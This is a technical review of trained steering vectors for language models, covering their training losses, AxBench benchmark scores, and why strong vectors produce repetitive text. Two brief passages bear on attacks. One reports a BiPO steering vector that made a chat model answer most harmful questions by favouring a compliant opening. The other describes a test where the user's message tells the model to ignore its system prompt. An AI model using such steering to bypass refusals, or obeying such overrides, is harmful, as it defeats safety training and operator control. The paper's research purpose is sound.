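# Degeneration, overfitting and instability in trained steering vectors

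## Steering vectors and the three failures

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during its original training, don't change. One vector makes a chatbot work gambling terms into its answers, and another makes it refuse more requests. A vector holds only a few thousand numbers, and removing it returns the model to its original behavior.

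One can compute such a vector directly from the model's activations on example texts, or train it by gradient descent, which makes small repeated corrections and is also used to train the models themselves. Trained vectors steer better, by a wide margin on the main benchmark, but critics say they have three faults. They can make the model write repetitive or broken text, they can overfit the examples, and their results can vary widely with the training settings.

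### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the token's activation. This list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and roughly 2,000 in a model with two billion weights. A language model is a stack of layers (twelve in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer takes in the activations of the current token and the tokens before it, computes a new list of the same length, and adds that list to the current token's activation. The activation is therefore a running total of the layers' contributions so far, which researchers call the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

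Steering changes one step of this. At a chosen layer, the activation h becomes

h + a·v

where v is the steering direction and a is a single number, the steering factor, that sets the strength. With a toy activation of three entries, h = (0.5, −1, 2), a direction v = (1, 0, −1) and a = 2, the steered activation is (2.5, −1, 0). As Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out, the model then computes everything downstream from the shifted values. The layers above read the shifted stream, and so do the tokens that come later, since they look back at the steered one. In the usual practice the vector goes in at every token of the prompt and every token of the answer, so the model gets the same push over and over for as long as it writes.

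The strength matters because it sets the length of a·v relative to h. If a·v is much shorter than h, the sum is nearly h and little changes. If a·v is much longer, the sum points nearly along v whatever the text was, and the layers above receive little information about the prompt.

### Computing a vector and training one

The standard untrained vector is the difference in means. Take texts that show a concept and texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

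v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Im and Li proved that the difference in means is the best choice in one sense. Suppose the texts come in pairs, and we want a single v that moves each activation without the concept as close as possible to its partner with the concept, measured by squared distance. The best v is then the average of the differences within pairs, for the same reason that the mean is the number closest, in squared error, to a set of numbers. Their experiments on Llama-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, mostly fit the theorem. On multiple-choice questions about refusing requests, for instance, the difference in means reached 90% accuracy, against 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and about 65% for two vectors based on principal components.

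But the theorem is about activations. The squared distance doesn't measure the text the model goes on to write, so a vector that moves the averages perfectly could still produce poor answers.

Training a steering vector starts with the text it should produce. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the small GPT-2 and adjusted a random vector by gradient descent to make one chosen sentence as probable as possible. When they added the finished vector at a middle layer and let the model write, it reproduced the sentence almost word for word, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a target text. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to vectors that recovered the sentence exactly.

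To steer a model towards a concept rather than make it recite one sentence, researchers train a single vector on many responses that share the concept but otherwise differ, hoping the vector picks up what they share. The language-modelling objective trains the vector to raise the probability of these responses. The preference objective instead trains it to make a response with the concept more likely relative to one without it.

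### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods at scale, and later papers on trained vectors report scores on it. The benchmark starts from short descriptions of concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". It has four subsets of 500 concepts, one for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both open models from Google.

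Every concept comes with 144 training examples. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the 72 responses with the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the 72 without it, in reply to a separately drawn set of instructions. The difference in means therefore compares texts that differ in author and topic as well as in the concept, which may hurt its performance. The responses with the concept can be odd. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) show one that uses casino language to answer a request for a list of minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, describing House Martell as a slot machine that pays out unexpectedly. The normal answer they generated to make a preference pair is a plain list of ten houses.

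The test uses new instructions from AlpacaEval, a public instruction-following benchmark. For each concept, the steered model answers ten instructions at each of 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. Five of the instructions are used to pick the best strength, and the reported result comes from the other five. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent.

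The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, because a single zero makes the overall score zero. An ordinary average would give both answers 1.33. Giving zero to an answer that fails completely on one count seems right for steering, because perfectly written text about casinos doesn't help someone who asked which herbs to dry.

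| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Vector trained on the language-modelling objective | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The top and bottom rows come from the AxBench paper, and the middle row comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues. Prompting does not depend on the layer; its scores vary across the columns because each subset has its own concepts.

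The first column shows the usual argument for training. At layer 10 of the smaller model, a trained vector scores more than twice as high as the untrained one and almost as high as a prompt that asks for the concept. But this column makes the trained vector look too strong, because prompting is well ahead on the larger model. Wu, Yu and colleagues also found prompting ahead on Gemma-3-27B, where it scored 1.547 and the trained vector scored 1.228.

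People still train vectors partly because a user's message can override a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation) more easily than it can override a vector. In one experiment, the aim was to keep a behaviour out of the answers while the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt against the behaviour scored 0.275, and a trained vector with its sign reversed scored 0.700.

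None of these scores is high in absolute terms. Each answer gets three grades of 0, 1 or 2, which combine into an overall score of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.297 therefore means that at least 70% of the answers scored zero, and an average of 0.663 means that at least a third did. An answer with no trace of the concept, a fluent answer to a different question and gibberish all get the same zero, so diagnosing a failure requires looking at the three separate grades or the text. Wu and colleagues also noticed that vectors trained without the marker that ends a response scored high, and suspected that the judge gives longer answers higher scores.

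### The three failures

Degeneration is output that collapses into repeated tokens, repeated phrases or ungrammatical fragments. It has occurred since the first trained vectors. Subramani and colleagues averaged their sentence vectors for negative restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for positive ones, and added the result to the vector for "the taste is excellent!". At strength 1.0 the addition had no effect. At 1.5 the model wrote "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", but at 2.0 it wrote coherently again, saying that the taste was unpleasant. Subramani and colleagues found that repetition like that at 1.5 was a common problem at higher strengths.

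Overfitting has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. In the usual machine-learning sense, a vector overfits when it does well on its training responses but badly on new prompts. This is a reasonable concern with 72 examples per concept, and one can check for it by testing the vector on new prompts.

The other sense of overfitting concerns how the vector produces its effect. A model trained on a lot of text about gambling presumably has an internal representation of the subject, which it uses when casinos come up. A trained vector might work by activating that representation. It might instead impose the training responses on the model, raising the probability of the 72 responses by favoring words like "cards" and "stakes" and the strained similes that gpt-4o-mini used, without activating the representation. Evidence for one kind of overfitting is not evidence for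 the other. A vector that imposes the training responses could still pass a test on new prompts, because casino similes fit into an answer about almost anything, and a vector that uses the model's own representation could still fail on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) most directly criticize trained vectors for imposing preferences on a model, in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*. They blame overfitting and unnatural output on the strong objectives that trained vectors borrow from fine-tuning (the further training of a model's own weights). In their abstract, they hypothesize that effective steering requires finding the model's internal mechanisms, "not the enforcement of external preferences".

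Instability means that results depend heavily on settings that should matter little: the learning rate, the vector's initial size, the layer and the strength. In the AxBench paper, a vector trained on the language-modelling objective scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the worst result of any method there. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) list that score next to the 0.663 in the table above, which came from a vector with the same form and objective. They say the main difference is that the AxBench vector was trained with its steering factor fixed at 1, while the later one was trained with factors drawn at random from a set. They also ran 72 trial configurations to choose their settings, so the factor may not explain the whole gap. A ninefold gap under one objective makes it risky to judge that objective by a single published score.

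### The objective or the push?

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, whether or not the vector was trained. Degeneration, overfitting and instability are usually blamed on the training objective. Which of them does the objective cause, and which would occur with any vector of the same size?

There is some evidence that the failures come from pushing on the activations rather than from training the vector. In the AxBench experiments, a larger steering factor lowered the instruction score for every steering method, including the untrained ones. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports something similar in newer models, using a vector made without a training objective. To make models more suspicious of what a code-running tool returned, the experiment took the mean activation after a corrupted result, subtracted the mean after a correct one, and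 added the difference to the models' activations. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B all lost accuracy even when the tool was right. However, a model that has become suspicious of its tools will also reject good results, so the lost accuracy may come from the steering working too well, which weakens this evidence.

The training objective clearly affects the overall score. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave each objective the same tuning budget at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and got 0.663 with the language-modelling objective, 0.756 with their own preference objective, RePS, and 0.199 with an earlier preference objective, BiPO. These overall scores don't show which failure accounts for the differences.

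The two causes are hard to separate because the objective also affects the size of the push. The AxBench paper scales its difference-in-means vector to length 1 before multiplying by the strength. Wu, Yu and colleagues let training set the length, and their vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30 before any multiplication by the factor. An objective could therefore cause degeneration by making the vector long, even if its direction is fine. Separating the causes would require comparing pushes of equal length, at the same layer and on the same tokens. The AxBench scores do not come from such a comparison, since each method uses the strength that scores best for each concept.

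## What the training objectives reward

Gradient descent trains a steering vector by reducing a loss, a single number computed from the model's predictions while the vector is in place. The language-modelling objective, BiPO and RePS are different losses, but all three use the probabilities of responses fixed in advance, so their formulas show what a vector has to do to get a low loss.

In these formulas, x is the prompt, y is the plain response and y_c is the response with the concept. The unsteered model gives the responses probabilities p(y) and p(y_c), and the steered model gives them p_v(y) and p_v(y_c). The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is very small, so the losses use its natural logarithm. A 100-token response with a log-probability of −80 averages −0.8 per token, so a typical token has a probability of about 45%. With a log-probability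 of −260, a typical token has a probability of about 7%.

### The language-modelling loss

The language-modelling loss uses only the response with the concept:

loss = −log p_v(y_c) = −Σ log p_v(token i of y_c, given x and tokens 1 to i − 1 of y_c)

The sum has one term per token, and each term shrinks towards zero as the steered model gives that token a higher probability.

The condition "given tokens 1 to i − 1 of y_c" is called teacher forcing. In the casino answer that compares House Martell to a slot machine, the model predicts "machine" after reading the correct text up to "slot", even if it would have written something else itself. This makes training efficient, because the model can process the whole response in one pass and every token contributes a correction. But training never covers what happens after the model writes a bad token, because the examples contain no bad tokens to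 continue from.

A vector can lower this loss by making anything the responses share more likely, including gpt-4o-mini's phrasing. The loss also weighs all tokens equally, though some reflect the concept much more than others. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, trained vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. Their example responses were 512 tokens long, but training worked much better on the first 64 tokens alone. They think this is because a refusal is usually clear early in the response. With the full response, a vector can lower the loss by making the later sentences of a refusal more likely, which has little effect on whether the model refuses.

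### BiPO

A preference loss also uses the plain response y, so whatever y and y_c share, such as the subject of the question, should largely cancel. But in the AxBench data, the two responses can differ in more than the concept. In the casino pair, y_c is a paragraph and y is a bulleted list, so a vector could widen the gap between their likelihoods just by favoring paragraphs.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, proposed BiPO after seeing untrained vectors fail to change what a model wrote. One such vector came from activations on multiple-choice answers and was meant to make Llama-2-7b-chat seek wealth. The question was whether to keep a find of buried gold secret or report it. Cao and colleagues added the vector and filled in the greedy option as the model's answer, and the model still went on to recommend honesty. They decided to train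 on the probabilities of complete responses instead:

margin = [log p_v(y_c) − log p(y_c)] − [log p_v(y) − log p(y)]

loss = −log σ(0.1 · margin)

The two brackets are how much the vector changes the log-probabilities of y_c and y. The margin is how far the vector has shifted the model towards y_c and away from y, relative to the unsteered model, which is the reference model. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, so the loss is close to zero when the margin is large and positive. The 0.1 is a weight, β, and the smaller it is, the larger the margin must be before the loss levels off.

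BiPO's formula comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy, but BiPO doesn't need a copy because removing the vector restores the original model.

The "bi-directional" part is a random sign. At each training step the method draws d, which is +1 or −1, and adds d·v to the activations instead of v:

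loss = −log σ(d · 0.1 · margin with d·v added)

When d is −1, the model runs with the vector subtracted, and the loss falls if the plain response becomes more likely relative to the one with the concept. This trains one vector to add the behavior when it is added and remove the behavior when it is subtracted. The original BiPO algorithm of Cao and colleagues draws d only from the two values −1 and 1. In their RePS paper, Wu and colleagues write BiPO's distribution as U(−1, +1), which looks like a draw from the whole interval. Such a draw would often land near zero, where the vector would barely affect the model and would receive little gradient.

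The vector starts at zero. Both brackets are then zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

### RePS

Wu and colleagues built RePS from BiPO and SimPO, a fine-tuning method that works like DPO without the reference model. The RePS loss has one part for adding the concept and another for removing it. The part for adding it uses this margin, where |y| is the number of tokens in y:

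margin₊ = β₊ · log p_v(y_c) / |y_c| − log p_v(y) / |y|

β₊ = max(log p(y) − log p(y_c), 1)

Length normalization divides the sum of a response's token log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Without it, a long response would look less likely than a short one of the same quality, because each extra token lowers the sum. The normalization may also introduce a failure mode of its own, according to *REFA*, a paper on preference training without a reference model.

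The scaling term β₊ is the gap between the two log-probabilities in the unsteered model, or 1 if the gap is smaller than 1. One training example explains fixed assets in finance by comparing them to proteins and enzymes. An unsteered model would almost never write that, so the gap is large and y_c gets a large weight. Despite the name "Reference-free Preference Steering", RePS still uses the unsteered model's probabilities, but only to set a fixed weight for each pair.

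For the removal part, nothing is added to the activations. A projection takes out whatever component an activation already has along v:

h ← h − (max(h·v, 0) / ‖v‖²) · v

h·v is the dot product and ‖v‖ is the length of v. With v = (1, 0, −1) and h = (2.5, −1, 0), the dot product is 2.5 and ‖v‖² is 2, so the projection subtracts 1.25·v and leaves (1.25, −1, 1.25), whose dot product with v is zero. The activation (0.5, −1, 2) has a dot product of −1.5 with v, so it already points away from the concept and the projection does not change it.

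The model should now prefer the plain response. Writing p₀ for its probabilities after the projection, the margin and the total loss are

margin₋ = β₋ · log p₀(y) / |y| − log p₀(y_c) / |y_c|

β₋ = max(log p(y_c) − log p(y), 1)

loss = −log σ(margin₊) − log σ(margin₋)

β₋ is generally 1, because the unsteered model nearly always finds y more likely than y_c. Wu and colleagues also tried training without the removal part during their tuning runs and rejected that version on its performance.

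### From the loss to the vector

All three losses reach the vector by the same route. For each token t, let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's activation at the steered layer. It is a list of numbers that gives, for each entry of the activation, how fast the loss would rise if that entry rose. Since the steered activation is h_t + a·v, raising an entry of v by a small amount raises the same entry of every steered activation by a times that amount. The chain rule then gives

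gradient on v = a · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

Wu and colleagues prove this for a single activation, and the sum follows because the same v goes in at every token. For BiPO, a is the sign d. (The removal part of RePS has a different formula, since it subtracts a projection instead of adding a·v.)

Suppose a = 2 and there are two tokens, with g_1 = (0.1, −0.2, 0) and g_2 = (0.3, 0.2, −0.1). The gradient on v is 2 · (0.4, 0, −0.1) = (0.8, 0, −0.2), and training moves v in the opposite direction. The second entry of v doesn't change because the two tokens' contributions to it cancel. Over thousands of tokens, contributions specific to one token should partly cancel in the same way, while those that recur across responses add up. The recurring part may be the concept or a habit of whoever wrote the responses.

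Training can move v in directions that the frozen model doesn't use. Wu and colleagues contrast steering vectors with BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only the bias terms inside a model's layers. The layer's frozen weights filter the gradient on each bias and so limit how the bias can change, whereas a steering vector can move in any direction of the residual stream.

### One pair under three losses

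An example with invented numbers shows how different the losses are. Take a response y and a concept response y_c, each 100 tokens long. In the unsteered model, log p(y) is −80 and log p(y_c) is −260. After some training, log p(y) is −150 and log p(y_c) is −120 in the steered model, so the concept response is now more likely.

BiPO's margin is (−120 + 260) − (−150 + 80) = 210. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives 21, where the logistic curve is almost flat.

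The scaling term in RePS is −80 + 260 = 180, and its margin for adding the concept is 180 · (−1.2) + 1.5 = −214.5. This is far out on the negative side of the logistic curve, where the loss is nearly linear and the gradient is at full strength.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two log-probabilities, for BiPO with a plus sign and for the adding part of RePS. The values in the early columns hold when the steered model is still close to the unsteered one.

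| Loss | Early: y_c up | Early: y down | Later: y_c up | Later: y down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language modelling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BiPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00000000008 | 0.00000000008 |
| RePS | 1.8 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.01 |

On this pair, RePS is nearly a language-modelling loss multiplied by 1.8. The plain response gets 1/180 of the weight of the concept response. The removal part adds little, because its weights are about 0.0014 if the projection barely changes the model. The logistic function wouldn't slow RePS down later in training, because with the log-probability of y at −150, the margin becomes positive only when the tokens of y_c have an average probability above 99%.

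BiPO's gradient, by contrast, becomes negligible much earlier than the table shows. It falls to 1% of its maximum once the margin reaches 46, for instance with y_c at −237 and y at −103. At that point, the probability of a typical token of y_c has risen from 7% to 9%, and the plain response is still far more likely. This may be enough when the model was already close to showing the behavior, but it is probably not enough to make a model put casino similes into a list of noble houses.

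The result for RePS assumes that the scaling term uses log-probabilities of whole responses, as Wu and colleagues print it. With per-token averages, β₊ would be 1.8 instead of 180. The margin would be about −0.7, y_c would get only 1.8 times the weight of y, and RePS would be a real preference loss. Cheng and colleagues trained with a version of RePS that has only the adding part, and they put a further factor φ into the scaling term, trying values of 0.02 and 0.00001. If φ multiplies the whole gap, the scaling term in the example falls to 3.6 with φ = 0.02 and to its minimum of 1 with φ = 0.00001. They chose 0.02 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.00001 for Llama-3.2-3B, so at least the Llama vector didn't need a large scaling term to steer refusals.

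The optimizer also weakens the contrast between BiPO and RePS. All three groups used Adam or its close variant AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore hardly changes the steps, so RePS's starting weight, 36 times BiPO's, doesn't matter much. But Adam rescales the gradient after adding the contributions of y_c and y, so it preserves the ratio between them, which is 1 to 1 in BiPO and 180 to 1 in RePS. Adam also can't fully make up for BiPO's fading gradient, because its estimate of the usual size includes the earlier, larger gradients. With Adam's standard settings, that estimate reaches back about a thousand steps, and Wu and colleagues trained their BiPO vectors on Gemma-2-2B for only about 72 steps (12 passes through 72 pairs in batches of 12).

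If RePS is close to a language-modelling loss in practice, the two should produce similar vectors. Wu and colleagues found that the two vectors for the same concept had a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Cheng and colleagues, with their scaled-down term, report similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 between vectors from different methods. This also fits the arithmetic, but it is weak support because their comparison covers a single concept and includes the untrained difference in means.

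The resemblance is only partial. RePS scores higher on AxBench, and its output breaks down differently at very high steering factors. This may be because the scaling term weights the pairs unequally. A pair with a gap of 180 counts nine times as much as a pair with a gap of 20, so the examples furthest from the model's usual output dominate training. Wu and colleagues say more study is needed to explain why RePS does better.

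### When both responses become less likely

A margin can grow while the concept response gets less likely, as long as the plain response's likelihood falls more. Pal et al. and Razin et al. described this in 2024 for models fine-tuned with DPO, and Razin et al. named it likelihood displacement. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the loss has no term that controls which ones. *SLIME* (2026) makes the broader claim that margin-based losses in fine-tuning widen the gap between winning and losing responses, often at the expense of text quality.

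In the invented example, suppose the vector moves y from −80 to −150 and y_c from −260 to −270. BiPO's margin is −10 + 70 = 60, and with a plus sign its loss drops from 0.69 to 0.002, so the pair looks almost perfectly learned. The language-modelling loss rises from 260 to 270. The adding part of RePS also rises, by about 17, because of the scaling term. If the scaling term were at its minimum of 1, that part would fall from about 1.95 to 1.46. The scaling term, which makes RePS resemble a language-modelling loss, therefore also protects it against displacement.

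Long steering vectors can easily damage a model, so an extreme case is more worrying. Suppose a vector disrupts the model so badly that every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely at every step. Any two responses of 100 tokens are then equally likely. The unsteered model favored the plain response by 180, so BiPO's margin is 180 and its loss with a plus sign is practically zero, even though the steered model writes random tokens.

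BiPO's random sign gives some protection against vectors that merely disrupt the model. If a vector does the same damage when subtracted as when added, the loss with a minus sign is about 18, and the average over both signs is far worse than for a vector of zeros. A vector can do well only if it has opposite effects in the two directions. It could still do so by disrupting the model in one direction and making the plain response more likely in the other.

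AxBench scores can't show whether displacement happens in steering vectors, because the judge grades what the model writes and not the probabilities of the training responses. Recording log p_v(y) and log p_v(y_c) separately during training would be an easy way to check.

Research on fine-tuning suggests one remedy. *RePO* (2025) replaces the logistic function with a loss that is exactly zero once a pair's margin passes a threshold, so the pair no longer affects training. In its experiments, preference training could over-optimize the model, and the threshold was essential for preventing this. SimPO also has a target margin, but the RePS formula that Wu and colleagues print does not. Adding one to RePS might change little, since a margin of −214.5 is far below any reasonable threshold.

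### What the losses leave out

None of the three losses has a term for the length of v. Weight decay can shrink the vector slightly at every training step, but Wu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues set it to zero. Cao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.05 with a peak learning rate of 0.0005. They trained their power-seeking vector on 642 pairs in batches of 4, with 20 passes through the data, for a total of about 3,200 steps. Over those steps, weight decay shrinks the vector by roughly 4% in total, too little to restrain a vector that the loss is making longer.

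The training data limit the vector's length indirectly. If a·v is so large that the model loses information about the prompt, the model can't predict the words in the response that depend on the prompt, and the language-modelling loss rises. This limit applies only at the strengths used in training, and AxBench also tests the vectors at higher strengths. The removal part of the RePS loss doesn't limit the length, because it uses a projection that depends only on the direction of v.

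The training objectives also don't measure the quality of freely generated text. BiPO trains on whole responses, but these are fixed texts from a dataset. The model generates no text during training, although Cao and colleagues describe the method as letting it "speak up", in contrast with vectors taken from activations on prompts. A vector that makes the model repeat itself after 50 tokens would not increase any of these losses if the model still predicted the training responses well. Wu and colleagues tried to account for generated text outside the loss. They ran a trained vector on separate prompts, had another language model analyze the poor answers and write new training examples, and trained again, but the gains were minimal.

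The training set also contains no prompts on which the model should behave as before. Every prompt comes with a response that shows the concept, so the loss doesn't penalize a vector for harming arithmetic or factual recall unless the responses need them. Researchers can only measure such harm after training. Cao and colleagues tested for it with 30 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 45.9% unsteered and between 45.4% and 46.0% with four persona vectors added or subtracted at strength 1. With 1,710 questions, differences that small are well within chance. But multiple-choice questions need only a short answer, so they are a weak test of whether the model can still write.

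### Should training compare with the unsteered model?

Wu and colleagues dropped the reference model because steering usually aims at text that the unsteered model would avoid, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They argue that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model keeps the probability of the concept response close to its original value, and suspect that this is why BiPO fails to make drastic changes. They also cite a 2025 report by Turner and colleagues, who tried BiPO on Google's Gemini, as evidence that the method works less well on production-sized models.

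The worked example supports the conclusion, but the mechanism is a little different. The unsteered probabilities don't depend on v, so in BiPO's margin they are just a constant:

margin = log p_v(y_c) − log p_v(y) + 180

The 180 makes the loss level off sooner, but because it is a constant, it can't pull the vector back towards the original model. Without it, the weighted margin would start at −18 instead of 0, and the gradient would stay near full strength until y_c was almost as likely as y. Rarer concepts have a larger constant, so BiPO stops after closing a smaller share of the gap in likelihood between y_c and y.

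Stopping early could be an advantage when the target behavior is less unusual. Cao and colleagues mostly steered personas, for example by changing whether a chatbot says it would like to be president. A chatbot might plausibly answer that either way, so a small shift can be enough to change the answer. After that, further training would mainly fit the vector to the wording of particular responses. The MMLU scores are consistent with this but don't test it, because Cao and colleagues didn't train the same vectors without the reference model.

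The BiPO jailbreaking experiment counts against the claim that BiPO can't produce drastic changes. Llama-2-7b-chat answered none of the harmful test questions, either on its own or with two kinds of untrained vector, but it answered 73% of them with a BiPO vector. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, because the first few words can decide the whole answer. If the vector makes "Sure, here is" likely enough as an opening, the model's tendency to continue consistently can produce the rest. Changing the opening wouldn't be enough for a concept that has to run through every sentence, and most AxBench concepts are closer to that kind.

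The low AxBench scores for BiPO don't settle the question either, because BiPO and RePS differ in much more than the reference model. RePS also has length normalization, the scaling term and the projection. Wu and colleagues also trained RePS with strengths drawn at random from 2 to 20, but trained BiPO only with strengths of 1 and −1. Isolating the effect of the reference model would require training BiPO twice, with and without the constant, and keeping everything else the same.

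## Repetitive and incoherent text

None of the training losses measures what the model writes on its own, so none of them penalizes repetition. A strong vector produces repetition, rather than some other kind of bad text, largely because of how the model turns an activation into a choice of word. This explanation applies to any steering vector, trained or not.

### A constant push

A model computes the probabilities for the next token from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the final activation, rescaled to a standard size, with a fixed vector for that token. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, a steering vector added at a middle layer is still part of the final sum. If we ignore the rescaling and the vector's effect on later layers, steering adds the same amount to a token's logit at every step. That amount depends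 on the token and the steering factor, but not on the prompt or the text generated so far.

In this example with invented numbers, the direction is again v = (1, 0, −1), and the list for "joy" is (0.3, 0.1, −0.2). Their dot product is 0.5, so each unit of the steering factor raises the logit of "joy" by 0.5. The list for "dry" is (0.2, 0.7, 0.2), and its dot product with v is zero, so steering doesn't change its logit. If someone asks about drying herbs, "joy" starts 6 logits below "dry", and these are the only two candidates, then the probability of "joy" at factor a is σ(0.5a − 6), where σ is the logistic function from the preference losses.

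| Steering factor | Lead of "joy" over "dry", in logits | Probability of "joy" | Probability of "joy" ten times in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 40 | 14 | over 99.999% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that "joy" starts 6 logits behind at every step. In real models, a second "joy" straight after the first starts further behind because it is ungrammatical. If it starts 12 logits behind, it still trails by 2 at factor 20, with a probability of 12%, but at factor 40 it leads by 8 and the model almost always writes it. The steering doesn't weaken once the concept has appeared, so a large enough factor makes the model repeat the word even where that is ungrammatical.

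A concept has many words, and under a moderate push the model can alternate between them. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed how this variety disappears. They used difference-in-means vectors and a simplified model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept and the logits are a fixed matrix times the activation. In that model, each unit of the factor pushes a token's logit by an exactly constant amount. This amount is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it, plus a term that is the same for all tokens and so doesn't affect the probabilities.

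They proved that as the factor grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Only the tokens with the largest push keep rising, and they eventually become the most likely, however far behind they start. The example shows this if we add a third token, "delight", which starts 9 logits behind "dry" but gains 0.6 per unit. At factor 20, "joy" has a probability of 72% and "delight" 27%. At factor 50, "joy" has 12% and "delight" 88%.

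In a real transformer, the rescaling before the output stops the logits from growing forever. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits approach those that v would produce without a prompt. The model then draws every token from the same fixed probabilities. If a single token dominates, the output is one word over and over. If the probability is spread over dozens of tokens, the output should look more like words drawn at random from a short list, which is incoherent but not strictly repetitive.

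Experiments on eleven language models mostly fit the theory. At a steering factor of 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those under a "math" vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". For some layers and concepts, though, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a punctuation mark, and the text broke down without showing the concept. On a million tokens of web text, the models predicted best with no steering. In both theory and experiment, the damage at small factors grows with the square of the factor, so halving a small factor removes about three quarters of the damage.

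The constant-push account predicts more repetition at higher strengths, so it doesn't explain why Subramani and colleagues' restaurant sentence was repetitive at strength 1.5 and coherent again at 2.0. The layers above the steered one can respond to the vector in complicated ways, or this single sentence may be a fluke.

### Repetition feeds on itself

Researchers studied repetition in language models before steering vectors existed. Holtzman et al. (2020) described models that fall into loops when they always choose the most likely continuation. Welleck et al. (2019) partly attributed repetition to standard training, which only rewards predicting the next token, and added a penalty for repeated tokens. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) connects this work to a newer problem. Reasoning models can get stuck repeating an argument in slightly different words, which defenses against repeated phrases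 don't catch.

The older account doesn't directly apply to steering, because it concerned methods that choose text by maximizing likelihood. Wu and colleagues generated their AxBench answers at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability the model gives it. A model that writes this way usually escapes from a loop, because it eventually draws a different token. If the repeated token has a probability of 50% each time, ten repeats in a row happen about once in a thousand tries. A strong vector prevents this escape by making one token far more likely than the rest. When "joy" has a probability of 98%, drawing at random gives nearly the same text as always taking the most likely token.

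Once the text contains a few repeats, the model's own copying mechanisms can reinforce the repetition. Models contain induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. After "joy joy", an induction head favors another "joy". The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "repetition neurons" that work alongside induction heads. Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, while those in the top layers drive the model to copy it. Many repetition neurons also amplify signals from induction heads.

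Copying can start a loop at a strength where the vector alone would not. In the invented example at factor 8, "joy" trails "dry" by 2 logits and has a probability of 12%. If "joy" has already appeared three times by chance and each occurrence adds one logit, it leads by 1 logit and has a probability of 73%. Each further repeat makes the next more likely. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to break such loops during generation, describes the same process in unsteered models, where repetition reinforces itself and is hard to escape once the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

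There is probably more than one kind of loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition that the prompt sets up as a pattern to continue. Different attention heads mattered in the first repeats and in later cycles, and the model could produce the same repetitive output with different levels of confidence. According to the survey, one of the two mechanisms they found needs no pattern to copy, because attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as newlines, and the loop continues from there. A strong vector might also trigger this collapse, since it makes the activations of all tokens more alike, but this is a guess because Mahaut and Franzon studied loops with other causes.

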